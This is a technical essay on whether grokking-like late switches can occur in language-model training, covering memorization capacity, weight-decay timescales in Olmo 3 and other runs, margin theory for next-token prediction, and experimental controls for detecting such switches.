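A model can interpolate its training data only if it can store what it cannot predict. *How much can language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) measured this capacity. It separates information about a specific dataset (unintended memorization) from information about the process that generated the data (generalization). Random data contain nothing to generalize, so anything a model learns from them is memorization. GPT-style models trained on random data stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) found about 2 bits per parameter for models that saw each item 1,000 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

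By a rough estimate, the seven-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 cannot interpolate its pretraining data, although it could memorize a small, heavily repeated part of it. The loss floor of 0.317 nats per byte from the first section equals 0.46 bits per byte, or about 1.8 bits per token if a token averages four bytes. The 5.93 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's main mix then contain about 11 trillion bits that no model can predict. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store 25 billion bits. Those 11 trillion bits are about 430 times its capacity, and the ratio would still be about 60 if every document appeared seven times.

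The model trained on a billion tokens, by contrast, has enough capacity to store all the unpredictable bits in its pool. The pool contains about 1.8 billion of them, and the model's capacity is 5.4 billion bits by Morris and colleagues' figure or 3 billion by Allen-Zhu and Li's. A fine-tuning set of a few million tokens is smaller still, so capacity is rarely an obstacle in fine-tuning.

Morris and colleagues also report that models memorize until their capacity is full, at which point "grokking" begins. They were comparing models trained on larger and larger datasets, so this is not a late switch, which occurs as training continues on the same data.

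### How large a model must be to grok

Enough capacity does not guarantee that a model will memorize first and generalize later. To test this, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers of many widths on half of the table for division modulo a prime $p$ in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*. They measured how many epochs each model took to generalize and, to isolate memorization, how long the same model took to fit random labels with the same information content.

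The smallest models learned neither the training set nor the test set. Somewhat larger ones generalized without delay, and only the largest memorized the training set before generalizing. Capacity alone does not explain where the delay begins. For example, at $p = 107$ the training set contains about 38,000 bits. A model with 137,000 parameters could store about 108,000 bits by Song and Ye's estimate, yet at least one of its ten runs showed no delay.

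Song and Ye explain this as a race. If $f$ is the fraction of a model's capacity that the dataset would fill, memorization took roughly

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12\, e^{11.1 f}$$

epochs in their experiments. That is 37 epochs when the dataset would fill a tenth of the capacity, but about 3,100 when it would fill half. Larger models therefore memorize the same data faster, and a delay appears once memorization overtakes generalization. Across ten primes, the model size at which the two times are equal ranked the onset of grokking almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.988), although the actual onset was typically about 32% below it.

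Song and Ye extrapolated their curves and predicted that no model size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. This was roughly right. Five combinations of model size and a prime above 168 still showed a delay in all ten runs, but no model size did at 193, 197 or 199. Some individual runs still grokked, including 30 of the 190 at $p = 199$.

If grokking in language models also requires memorization to come before generalization, it is unlikely to appear in pretraining, because a model cannot first memorize a corpus that exceeds its capacity many times over. Results from modular division may not carry over to text, though, because a model learns many skills at once from a corpus. It might memorize the few repeated examples of a rare skill before it learns the skill itself.

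The capacity figure also depends on the training setup. Song and Ye measured only 0.785 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of Morris and colleagues' value. They trained with dropout and a weight decay of 1.0, ten times the usual setting, which may explain some of the difference. At 0.785 bits per parameter, the model with 1.5 billion parameters could not store everything unpredictable in its billion tokens. When a model's capacity is this close to the amount it would need to store, only measuring its loss on old batches can show whether it interpolates.

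### Elapsed decay timescales

The remaining condition concerns time. Each step of weight decay multiplies the weights by $1-\eta_t\lambda$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$. Over a whole run these factors multiply to about $e^{-n}$, with

$$n = \lambda \sum_t \eta_t.$$

Here $n$ is the number of decay timescales that have elapsed. In Lyu and colleagues' theorem, the switch comes after about $\log\alpha$ timescales, where $\alpha$ is the scale of the initial weights. Their modular-addition network fitted its training set within 0.2 timescales and generalized after about two, so the formula gives the right order of magnitude.

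The timescale differs greatly between stages of language model training. For example, pretraining with a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ and a weight decay of 0.1 has a timescale of about 33,000 steps, which a long run exceeds many times. With the same weight decay, fine-tuning at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ has a timescale of a million steps, so 2,000 steps cover 0.2% of it. RLVR at $10^{-6}$ has a timescale of ten million steps, so 2,000 steps cover 0.02%.

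Published settings lead to the same conclusion. This calculation for Olmo 3 assumes a weight decay of 0.1, which *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes as the standard default. The larger model has a timescale of about 17,000 steps at its peak learning rate and trained for about 656,000 steps, which would be 39 timescales at a constant peak rate. Its learning rate actually fell along a cosine curve to about a tenth of the peak, and summing over that schedule gives about 23. Calculations that use only the peak rate can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

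*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) uses documented settings for pretraining OLMo-1B, an earlier model from the same institute, but fine-tunes it with a weight decay of only $10^{-7}$. At its learning rates, one weight-decay timescale would take at least a hundred billion steps.

| Run | Peak learning rate | Weight decay | Steps | One timescale at the peak rate | Timescales elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
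| Lyu and colleagues, modular addition | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 10 million (at the jump) | 5 million steps | 2 |
| Song and Ye, division modulo 97 | 0.001 | 1.0 | up to 50,000 | 1,000 steps | up to 50 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters, pretraining | 0.0003 | 0.1 (assumed) | 1.4 million | 33,000 steps | 21 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters, pretraining | 0.0006 | 0.1 (assumed) | 656,000 | 17,000 steps | 23 |
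| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters, midtraining | 0.0002 | 0.1 (assumed) | 48,000 | 48,000 steps | 0.5 |
| *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, pretraining | 0.0004 | 0.1 | 48,000 | 25,000 steps | 1.9 |
| *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, fine-tuning | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | not needed | 100 billion steps or more | practically 0 |

Continued pretraining falls in between. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) uses a default peak learning rate of $4\times10^{-5}$ and a decay of 0.1, so one timescale is at least 250,000 steps. With the paper's batches of about a million tokens, a run would need more than 260 billion tokens to last one timescale. Closed laboratories do not publish such settings or how often they repeat their data, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for most leading models.

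Long pretraining runs pass through many timescales because the settings that produce this give the lowest loss. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models and found that the best timescale, as a fraction of the run, fell from about 1.0 at one token per parameter to around 0.01 at 1,000. (Their fitted exponent, about −0.52, would make the second figure closer to 0.03.) By their fitted law, the smaller Olmo 3 model, with about 850 tokens per parameter, should complete roughly 33 timescales, counted at the peak learning rate as in their paper. The assumed decay gives 42. The agreement is worse for the larger model, where the law predicts 15 and the assumed decay gives 39.

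The count does not predict when a switch will happen under AdamW, which, unlike the theorem's gradient flow, can keep changing the direction of the weights after the data are fitted. Bergsma and colleagues describe the weights as a moving average of past updates, where the timescale $1/(\eta\lambda)$ is the number of steps over which the average extends. They acknowledge that this description ignores how each update depends on the weights at the time.

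After $n$ timescales, a fraction $e^{-n}$ of the starting weights remains in the average. After 21 timescales, that is less than a billionth. After 0.2% of a timescale, it is 99.8%, so a fine-tuned model still has almost all of its pretrained weights, plus whatever the updates have added. The count applies only to weights that decay. The Olmo team, for example, exempts the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) from decay.

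A low count rules out only a switch driven by weight decay, since Kumar and colleagues' networks left the lazy regime without it.

### Does decay lack time wherever the data are fitted?

These numbers suggest that weight decay has plenty of time to act in pretraining, where the model cannot fit its data, but almost none in fine-tuning, where it can. If this were true of every run, the switch in Lyu and colleagues' theorem could not happen in language models.

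The rule fails for pretraining on repeated data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that more repetition requires a higher weight decay. A model with 30 million parameters needed values as high as 1.6, sixteen times the default. With that weight decay and a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, chosen here for illustration, the timescale would be 625 steps. Such a run can repeat its data many times and last for many timescales.

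However, strong decay can also destroy a network's fit to the training data, as it did in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, and a network that no longer fits its data does not meet the conditions for a late switch. The candidates are therefore runs on repeated data with enough decay to matter but not enough to prevent a fit. Part one of the check does not rule out a switch in these runs, so they are the ones worth putting through part two.

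### Measuring a switch

In a late switch, the model first fits the relevant examples, then its internal solution changes, and its behaviour on new inputs changes with it. The normalized margin, the error of the linearized model and the change in the kernel can track the change in the internal solution. An investigator should compute all three on the same fixed inputs at every checkpoint.

The normalized margin should keep rising after the fit if max-margin drift is at work. The standard definition divides by a power of the overall weight norm, which does not suit modern transformers. Olmo 3, for example, rescales the output of each attention and feed-forward layer to a standard size, so multiplying such a layer's last matrix by ten changes almost nothing. A crude substitute looks only at the final layer. If $h$ is the final internal vector and $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the output vectors of the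 correct token and its closest rival, then

$$\frac{(u_a-u_b)\cdot h}{\|u_a-u_b\|\,\|h\|}$$

is the cosine of the angle between $u_a-u_b$ and $h$, and it does not depend on the scale of either. If there are no bias terms, the numerator is the ordinary logit gap. A rising gap with a constant cosine means that the model is becoming more confident without changing its solution. The lowest few percent of the fitted examples are the ones to watch, because the theory concerns the smallest margins. A single minimum is too fragile, since one mislabelled example can determine it.

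To test for the lazy regime, the investigator compares the network with its linear approximation around an earlier checkpoint $w_0$. The error is

$$\frac{\|f(x;w)-f(x;w_0)-\nabla_w f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0)\|}{\|f(x;w)-f(x;w_0)\|}.$$

In the one-weight model from the previous section, the weight moves from 1 to 1.414 when the output multiplier is 1. The output changes by 1, but the linear approximation predicts 0.83, an error of 17%. With a multiplier of 100, the error is 0.25%. Software can compute the product of the gradient and the weight change without storing the gradient for every output, so the test is practical even for large models.

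The kernel shows whether the features have changed. If $K_s$ and $K_t$ are the matrices of kernel values for the fixed inputs at two checkpoints, their similarity is

$$\frac{\langle K_s,K_t\rangle}{\|K_s\|\,\|K_t\|},$$

where the numerator multiplies the matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The value is 1 if the kernel has changed only in overall size. For a model with billions of weights, the gradients are too large to store for many inputs, but random projections to a few thousand dimensions preserve their inner products approximately.

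The timing of a kernel change matters more than its size, because kernels change in all ordinary feature learning. In a late escape from the lazy regime, the kernel similarity would stay close to 1 and the linearization error close to 0 until well after the model fits the training data, and then both would change. If the cosine margin rises while the kernel stays the same, max-margin drift is the better explanation.

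For small models, an investigator can test for a switch more directly by separately training the max-margin classifier on the initial kernel features, which is the early solution in Lyu and colleagues' theorem, and seeing when the network's predictions start to differ from the classifier's.

### Controls

These measurements describe a change but don't identify its cause. To find the cause, an investigator has to go back to a checkpoint saved shortly before the change and continue training several copies of it under different conditions.

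The most informative comparison is between fresh and repeated data. One copy of the model continues training on examples it has already fitted, and another trains on new examples from the same source, with the same batch size, learning rate and number of updates. A late switch should occur in the copy trained on the old examples. If only the copy with fresh data changes, the model was learning from the new text. In a single-epoch run, the model may not have fitted the old examples yet, so the investigator must check their loss first.

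A second pair of copies, one with weight decay and one without, can test whether decay caused the late change. Turning decay off lets the weights grow, which lowers the effective learning rate. The copy without decay therefore needs a learning rate that rises with the weight norm, so that the ratio of update size to weight size in each layer stays the same in both copies. If the late change still appears without decay, decay either acted through the effective learning rate or was not involved. If it disappears, the shrinking of the weights itself mattered.

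The learning rate needs its own control. Some runs, including the longer one in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, keep the rate constant for most of training and lower it only at the end. A change during the constant phase cannot come from a falling learning rate. Olmo 3's cosine schedules have no such phase, so the investigator would have to hold the rate constant in a new copy. Lowering the rate to zero from each of several earlier checkpoints also helps. Ettinger and colleagues consider this feasible for their smaller model but too compute-intensive for the larger one. If an early checkpoint has the skill after this treatment, the skill was already there and hidden by noise.

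Finally, a single run is weak evidence. When Song and Ye raised the number of runs to ten for every combination of prime and model size, the shortest delay changed in 53 combinations, and in 12 of those a delay that had looked consistent no longer did.

### False positives

Counting only perfect answers as correct can make gradual learning look like a jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability 0.5. It produces the whole answer about once in a thousand attempts. At a probability of 0.9 per token it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 0.99 about 90%, though the per-token probability may have risen smoothly throughout. Ettinger and colleagues judge small models by the probability they assign to the correct answer, measured in bits per byte, because otherwise many tasks show no progress until the ability seems to emerge suddenly. A late switch should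 show up in the probability as well as in the score.

Selecting examples after seeing the results is an error that is harder to notice. If a model guesses at every checkpoint with a 50% chance of being right, about one question in a thousand will be wrong at the first five of ten checkpoints and right at the last five. Out of 100,000 questions, about 100 would look like perfect examples of grokking. Searching for training samples whose loss flattened early and pairing them with test questions that improved late creates the same problem. An investigator can avoid it by choosing the samples with a rule that ignores the later checkpoints, or by choosing them in one run and testing them in another.

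A falling learning rate can improve a model shortly before the end of training, when a late switch would also be most noticeable. It slows weight decay too. In the smaller Olmo 3 run, the weight decay timescale grows from 33,000 steps at the peak learning rate to 333,000 at the final rate, again assuming a decay coefficient of 0.1. Weight decay therefore has the least effect in the part of the run where the learning rate most strongly affects measured quality.

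Some late gains in accuracy occur because a reasoning model learns to finish its answers within the length limit, although its reasoning is no better. Earlier in training, the model may work out the right result but keep writing until it reaches the limit, and an automatic check then scores the answer as wrong. Plotting the share of truncated answers next to the accuracy reveals this. Two other useful tests are to run the old checkpoint with a higher limit or to make it state a result when it reaches the limit.

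The scoring method can also distort the delay, and could create or remove one in the same run. Song and Ye recorded training accuracy during each epoch with dropout on, but test accuracy after the epoch with dropout off. When they scored the training set without dropout as well, their random-label runs reached full memorization two to fourteen times sooner.

A real delay can still be too short for the proposed mechanism. At $p = 139$, some of Song and Ye's models counted as grokking with delays as short as two epochs, or about 38 steps. Weight decay alone shrinks the weights by less than 4% in that time, so such a short delay is not evidence for a switch like the one in Lyu and colleagues' theorem.

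## Margin and weight growth in single-epoch pretraining

The loss floor does not necessarily rule out max-margin drift in pretraining. The drift widens gaps that have no finite best value. The best gap between two plausible next tokens is finite, but most of the vocabulary is implausible at any given point in a text, and the gap to a token that never occurs there can grow without limit. After a few words about France, "Paris" and "a" may both be common, while thousands of other tokens never occur. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, proves that a linear model's odds between the tokens that do occur can converge while the gap to all the others keeps widening.

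### The margin theorem for next tokens

In the theorem, a training set is a list of distinct contexts, each with the proportions in which different tokens follow it. A fixed function turns context $j$ into a vector $h_j$. Training changes only the output matrix $W$, which has one row $w_v$ for each token $v$, and the logit of $v$ after context $j$ is $w_v\cdot h_j$. A token is "seen" after a context if it follows that context at least once in the training set, and "unseen" otherwise.

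The theorem has two conditions. Compatibility means that a single matrix can give every pair of seen tokens $a$ and $b$ the right log-odds after every context:

$$(w_a-w_b)\cdot h_j=\log\frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are their proportions after context $j$. Separability means that a single matrix can give all the seen tokens after each context the same logit, and every unseen token $u$ a logit at least 1 lower:

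$$(w_a-w_b)\cdot h_j=0,\qquad (w_a-w_u)\cdot h_j\ge 1.$$

Adding a multiple of the second matrix to the first keeps the odds between seen tokens the same and lowers the probability of unseen tokens towards zero. As the multiple grows, the loss approaches the entropy of the training data, but no finite weights can reach it.

Many matrices can satisfy the separability condition. Thrampoulidis shows that gradient descent with a small constant learning rate favours the one with the smallest norm, $W_{\text{mm}}$, whatever the starting weights. After many steps,

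$$W(t)\approx W^* + R(t)\,W_{\text{mm}},$$

where $W^*$ is finite and encodes the log-odds, while $R(t)$ grows without limit.

Suppose "Paris" follows a context 90 times and "a" follows it 10 times, and the vocabulary has only three other tokens. The difference between the logits for "Paris" and "a" tends to $\log 9$, or about 2.2. If this is the only context and its vector is the number 1, the logits tend to $1.1+0.6R$ for "Paris", $-1.1+0.6R$ for "a" and $-0.4R$ for each of the others, where $R$ grows during training. Increasing $R$ by 1 widens the gap between the seen and unseen tokens by 1 but doesn't change the gap between "Paris" and "a". The loss exceeds its floor of 0.33 by about $0.9e^{-R}$, which is 0.006 at $R=5$ and 0.00004 at $R=10$. The gradient that increases $R$ also shrinks in proportion to $e^{-R}$, so $R$ grows only like $\log t$, as in the original max-margin theorem.

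In Ji and Telgarsky's result, each example belongs either to the part of the data that settles or to the part that drifts, but here a single ambiguous context contributes to both. Margins can therefore grow even on tokens the model can never predict with certainty.

The growing part also depends only on which tokens have followed the context, not on how often. A 50 to 50 split between "Paris" and "a" would give the same $W_{\text{mm}}$. This makes the late solution sensitive to rare events. If the context occurs a 101st time and is followed by "Lyon", the gap between "Paris" and "Lyon" no longer grows forever, and its new target is $\log 90$, or about 4.5.

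### From a fixed list to a stream of text

Both conditions hold if the context vectors are linearly independent and have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts. Thrampoulidis leaves the exact threshold open, but the known threshold for ordinary two-class data is still half a dimension per example. A large language model has a few thousand dimensions at its output and is trained on trillions of contexts. Learned features can reduce this shortfall, since all the model's parameters then help to separate the contexts. But by the capacity estimate in the previous section, the smaller Olmo 3 model falls short by a factor of hundreds.

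Thrampoulidis considers it improbable in practice that every context is followed by only one distinct token in the training data. That is reasonable for contexts of a few words, but most long contexts occur only once, so a model would have to memorize the corpus to reach the entropy of the training data. The theorem is more relevant to frequent short patterns that the model treats as a single context whatever comes before them.

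Single-epoch training also has no fixed set of unseen tokens. Each batch is a new sample of text, so its gradient estimates the gradient of the loss on the whole distribution, in which misprints and garbled pages give almost any token some chance of appearing. If an odd token follows the France context once in a million times, the gap between it and "Paris" that minimizes the loss is 13.7. If it follows once in a billion times, that gap is 20.6. Both gaps are finite, but training can take a very long time to reach them. In the five-token example, with a learning rate of 1, the gap between "Paris" and a token that never occurs is about 14.6 after a million steps, and reaching 20.6 would take about 400 times as many steps.

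Over a run of realistic length, a gap growing toward a distant finite target looks much like one growing without limit. But the model in the theorem moves beyond anything the proportions in its training set require, whereas a widening gap to implausible tokens in a single pass is ordinary learning that brings the model closer to the true distribution of text.

### Learned embeddings and collapse

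Real models learn their context vectors along with the output matrix. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, extend the analysis to this case by assuming the network is expressive enough to give the context vectors any values. They add a squared penalty on both the context vectors and the output matrix, then follow the best solution as the penalty shrinks to zero. Shrinking the penalty stands in for longer training, but it does not prove what path training takes.

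The logits again split into a finite part that encodes frequencies and a growing part that depends only on which tokens follow which contexts. Their size is now measured by the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, because penalizing the squared entries of two matrices amounts to penalizing the nuclear norm of their product. The growing part therefore has the largest margin possible for its nuclear norm, which favours low-rank logits.

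Zhao and colleagues derive an effect from this that they call subspace collapse. Contexts followed by the same set of tokens in the training data get vectors that point in the same direction, even if the proportions of those tokens differ. A context with 90% "Paris" and 10% "a" would align with one that has 20% "Paris" and 80% "a", and their difference would remain only in the finite part. The effect is related to neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020 for image classifiers. When training continues after such a classifier has fitted its examples, the final features of images in the same class converge.

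To test the prediction, Zhao and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on simplified children's stories with a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts. They trained it until the loss was within about 0.0001 of the entropy of the training data, and the learned vectors showed the predicted pattern of similarities. A 12-layer model trained on 100 stories showed a similar pattern, but they had to compare its results with an approximation based on the overlap between the sets of seen tokens.

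These experiments show that the geometry can appear in a transformer, but under conditions that single-epoch pretraining lacks. The analysis assumes at least as many embedding dimensions as tokens in the vocabulary, and the smaller experiment had 128 dimensions for 104 tokens. Large models typically have a few thousand dimensions for 100,000 tokens or more. Aligned context vectors in a large model would be weak evidence on their own, because ordinary learning should also align the vectors of contexts with similar continuations. Stronger evidence would be alignment that keeps increasing after the loss on those contexts has levelled off, while frequencies matter less and less.

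### Growing weights are not growing margins

Weights can grow during pretraining. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) examined 104 checkpoints of the 220-million-parameter version of T5, an early language model from Google. The weight norm grew almost exactly like $\sqrt t$, and faster in later layers than in earlier ones. The cosine similarity between successive checkpoints quickly approached 1, which Merrill and colleagues interpret as a sign that the direction of the weights converges.

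The margin theorems predict that the norm grows and the direction settles, but simpler processes produce the same curves. The distance from the starting point grows like $\sqrt t$ if the steps are random and equal in size, or if they all point the same way and shrink like $1/\sqrt t$. Merrill and colleagues argue that transformers are approximately homogeneous and that this might explain the growth under simplifying assumptions, but they also expect the trend to depend heavily on the learning rate schedule.

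High similarity between successive checkpoints is also weak evidence that the direction has converged. In a random walk with 104 evenly spaced checkpoints, the last two would have a cosine similarity of 0.995, even though the direction never converges. The halfway and final checkpoints would have a similarity of only 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. Comparing distant checkpoints is therefore a much better test of convergence.

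If all the weights grow by the same factor, their direction stays fixed, but the attention scores spread apart and the softmax comes closer to an all-or-nothing choice. In the limit, which Merrill and colleagues call saturation, a head attends only to the positions with the highest score and averages over any ties. They measured how close several models were to this limit by multiplying all the weights by 1,000 and comparing the internal vectors before and after. In the final layer, the cosine similarity was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet, and 0.65 for RoBERTa. Small transformers that they trained reached 1.00, and most of their heads attended either to about one position or to almost all of the preceding text.

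This is evidence that training pushed these models towards a simpler kind of computation, but it is not evidence about their margins. Max-margin drift implies that the norm grows, at least in networks without normalization, but the norm can also grow while the normalized margin stays constant or falls. Showing drift in pretraining therefore requires a measure that doesn't depend on scale, such as the cosine margin from the previous section.

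### Attention logits

The same distinction applies to attention logits, which show the sharpest recent growth in large models. An attention logit is the inner product of a query vector from one token and a key vector from another. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes reports of a "MaxLogit explosion", in which the largest attention logit grows steadily, often almost linearly, until attention is too peaked and the gradients spike. The logit depends on the product of the query and key weights, so we would expect it to grow linearly if each grew like $\sqrt t$ in a fixed direction.

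Developers now limit this growth directly. Bai and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K2, introduced QK-Clip in 2025. It scales down an attention head's query and key weights when the head's largest logit exceeds a threshold. QK-Norm instead rescales the query and key vectors to a standard size. Either method prevents a model from approaching saturation through unlimited growth of its query and key weights.

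Large attention logits can have causes unrelated to margins. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a maximum logit of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Between 26 and 28 of the model's heads exceeded 100, the threshold that Bai and colleagues used. The paper attributes the large values to bias terms in attention-sink heads, which put most of their attention on a token that carries little information. During further training in which the model learned from a version of itself, the maximum stayed within 1% of its starting value, and the norms of the query and key weights changed by less than 0.05%.

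### How weight decay limits the drift

The preference for large margins remains under weight decay, but decay stops the weights partway to the max-margin direction. Thrampoulidis proves that the best solution under a limit on the norm also approaches that direction as the limit rises.

In the five-token example, with plain gradient descent and weight decay of strength $\lambda$, $R$ stops growing when the push from the data balances the pull of the decay:

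$$0.9\,e^{-R} \approx 1.2\,\lambda R.$$

This gives $R\approx 5.0$ for $\lambda=0.001$ and $R\approx 11.1$ for $\lambda=10^{-6}$. Reaching this value takes about $1/R$ of a decay timescale, so the widening ends early. More generally, for any linear model with fixed features trained by plain gradient descent with weight decay, the distance to the final solution shrinks by at least a factor of $e$ every decay timescale.

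By the estimates in the previous section, pretraining Olmo 3 took more than 20 timescales. A linear output layer on fixed features would have finished drifting long before the end of such a run. This suggests that a margin-driven change late in pretraining would have to come from the features. It doesn't prove this for Olmo 3, because AdamW follows different dynamics and a real model's features keep changing.

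### Weight decay as a learning rate control

Weight decay has another effect that can look like a late switch. In one-pass training, a model with weight decay often has a higher loss than one without it for most of the run, then a lower loss near the end. D'Angelo and colleagues cite the 2022 DeepMind study that introduced the Chinchilla model. In that study, weight decay lowered the final loss by about 0.02, but the advantage appeared only after about 80% of the training steps.

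D'Angelo and colleagues reproduced the late crossing of the loss curves in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. Training and validation loss were nearly equal even without weight decay. The researchers trace the crossing to the higher effective learning rate under weight decay, which speeds up learning but adds noise that hides the benefit until the learning rate falls. When they continued training from earlier checkpoints with a tiny learning rate, a checkpoint that started with a higher loss could end with a lower one, so the better solution was already there before the curves crossed.

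They then trained a model without decay and raised its learning rate so that the ratio $\eta_t/\|w_t\|$ matched that of a run with decay. The two loss curves coincided when they used 32-bit numbers, but the matched run diverged in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only seven fraction bits. In another test, with longer contexts and a learning rate of 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without decay diverged, and adding decay made training stable. In practice, decay thus helps one-pass training partly by improving optimization and partly by keeping it numerically stable.

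Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, tested the match much more widely, using models with 100 million to one billion parameters, several datasets and three optimizers, including AdamW and Muon. In each comparison, two runs had different learning rates and weight norms but the same effective learning rate at every step. Across 26 comparisons, the median difference in loss was 0.0025 and all were below 0.005. Changing only the random seed in one of their standard set-ups produced loss differences of 0.011 to 0.016.

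They also compared a decay of 0.1 with no decay, adjusting only the learning rate, and the losses differed by 0.0048 on average. In another run, they let the weight norm grow faster late in training than it did with a decay of 0.3, and the final loss was lower, so the benefit evidently did not come from small weights. The match depends on the architecture. Removing QK-Norm and fixing the adjustable scale factors in the other normalization layers raised the average difference to 0.018, more than the variation between seeds.

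These results are evidence against a switch driven by shrinking weights, as in Lyu and colleagues' theorem. Training loss in a single pass is in effect a test loss, so a switch that changed the model's predictions on much of its text should disturb the match between the loss curves. A switch could still affect too few tokens to show up in the average, or change the internal features while leaving the next-token predictions almost the same. Liu and colleagues limit their claim to the loss for the same reason, noting that models with matched loss curves may still differ in their representations or downstream performance.

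### How much decay lowers the loss

The reported benefit of weight decay ranges from small to very large. Chinchilla's figure is 0.02, while Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found a large gap between a decay of 0.1 and none, which grew with longer training for most optimizers. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* reports that values below 0.1 made little difference to the loss and that larger values could lower or raise it.

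Training length accounts for much of the disagreement about the best value. The next table gives Semenov and colleagues' training lengths in tokens per parameter.

| Runs | Tokens per parameter | Best decay for pretraining loss | Best decay for accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semenov and colleagues, 124 million parameters | about 8 to 68 | 0.5 (compared with 0.1) | – |
| Semenov and colleagues, 124 million parameters | about 135 | 0.1 | – |
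| *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Llama-2, 0.5 and 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Both groups found that strong weight decay gave the lowest pretraining loss in short runs, while a value of 0.1 was best at around 140 tokens per parameter. This fits Bergsma and colleagues' law that longer runs need a longer decay timescale and so weaker decay. Weak decay sometimes seems to do nothing, possibly because the run lasts only a fraction of a decay timescale, which is too short for decay to affect the weights much.

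The large gap between some weight decay and none probably has more to do with the learning rate. Semenov and colleagues varied the decay but kept each optimizer's learning rate the same, so in their runs without decay the effective learning rate fell as the weights grew, and it fell further in longer runs. When D'Angelo and colleagues and Liu and colleagues raised the learning rate to compensate, the gap almost disappeared. Decay therefore helps a lot when the learning rate schedule is fixed but, apart from its effect on numerical stability, much less when the schedule can change.

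Weight decay can also make the loss worse when runs are compared halfway through training, because its benefit appears only as the learning rate falls. Semenov and colleagues lowered the learning rate to 1% of its peak and D'Angelo and colleagues to 10%, which may have made the final benefit larger in Semenov and colleagues' runs.

### Similar loss, different model

The last column of the table shows that a lower pretraining loss does not always mean better performance after fine-tuning. For the OLMo-2 model with 140 tokens per parameter, the validation loss was 2.609 with a weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0. After fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks, the two models with higher losses performed noticeably better than the one with the lowest. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* found that stronger decay, within a reasonable range, also helped on tests of language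 understanding and on a safety task.

The researchers also trained linear classifiers on each layer's vectors to recognize a text's topic or sentiment, and these were generally more accurate for models with stronger decay. Decay also affected the product of the query and key matrices, which determines where a head attends. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the product's effective rank, because penalizing the squared entries of the two matrices favours a product of low rank. Zhao and colleagues use the same equivalence. But at the default decay of 0.1, which most developers use, the product was close to full rank, so this bias was weak.

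Stronger decay also narrowed the gap between the final model's loss on its training data and its loss on new text. D'Angelo and colleagues found almost no gap even without decay, but the two findings are compatible if the gap is small and decay shrinks it further.

These differences show that models with similar losses can have different internal solutions, so matched loss curves cannot settle the question of implicit bias. The differences do not show a late switch, because they come from separate runs with different decay and could have developed gradually from the start of training.

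These results also do not show that decay itself caused the differences, because stronger decay also raises the effective learning rate. The study varied the pretraining learning rate along with the decay and still found a benefit from stronger decay, but it did not match the effective rate step by step. To separate the two effects, researchers could match the effective rate with and without decay, as in the controls of the previous section, then compare the models' layers and their performance after identical fine-tuning. If the differences disappeared, decay would have shaped the features only through step size. If they remained, researchers could use checkpoints from both runs to check whether the differences grew steadily or appeared late, after the loss on the relevant text had stopped falling.

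## Kernel behaviour and feature learning in pretraining

A model can switch late from kernel behaviour to feature learning only if it stays in the lazy regime until it has fitted the relevant examples. Kumar and colleagues' networks stayed lazy that long because they had a large output scale. Whether a language model starts out lazy depends on its initial weights, learning rate, width and depth. Some developers set these so that the model learns features from the first steps.

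### Width and learning rate

Width tends to make training lazy because many small weight changes add up at the output. Under the standard parameterization (the usual rules for setting initial weights and learning rates), a network trained with small enough steps becomes lazy as its width goes to infinity. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) suggests that practical networks still learn features because their width is finite and their steps are larger than this theory allows.

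The loss function affects how large the learning rate can be. In theory, plain feed-forward networks trained by stochastic gradient descent need a learning rate that falls in inverse proportion to the width, so widening a network from 256 to 4,096 cuts the rate by a factor of 16. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) shows that with cross-entropy the rate can instead fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the width, which cuts it by a factor of only 4. The logits then grow without limit as the width increases, but training remains stable and the network learns features even at infinite width. With the squared loss, training diverges at such rates.

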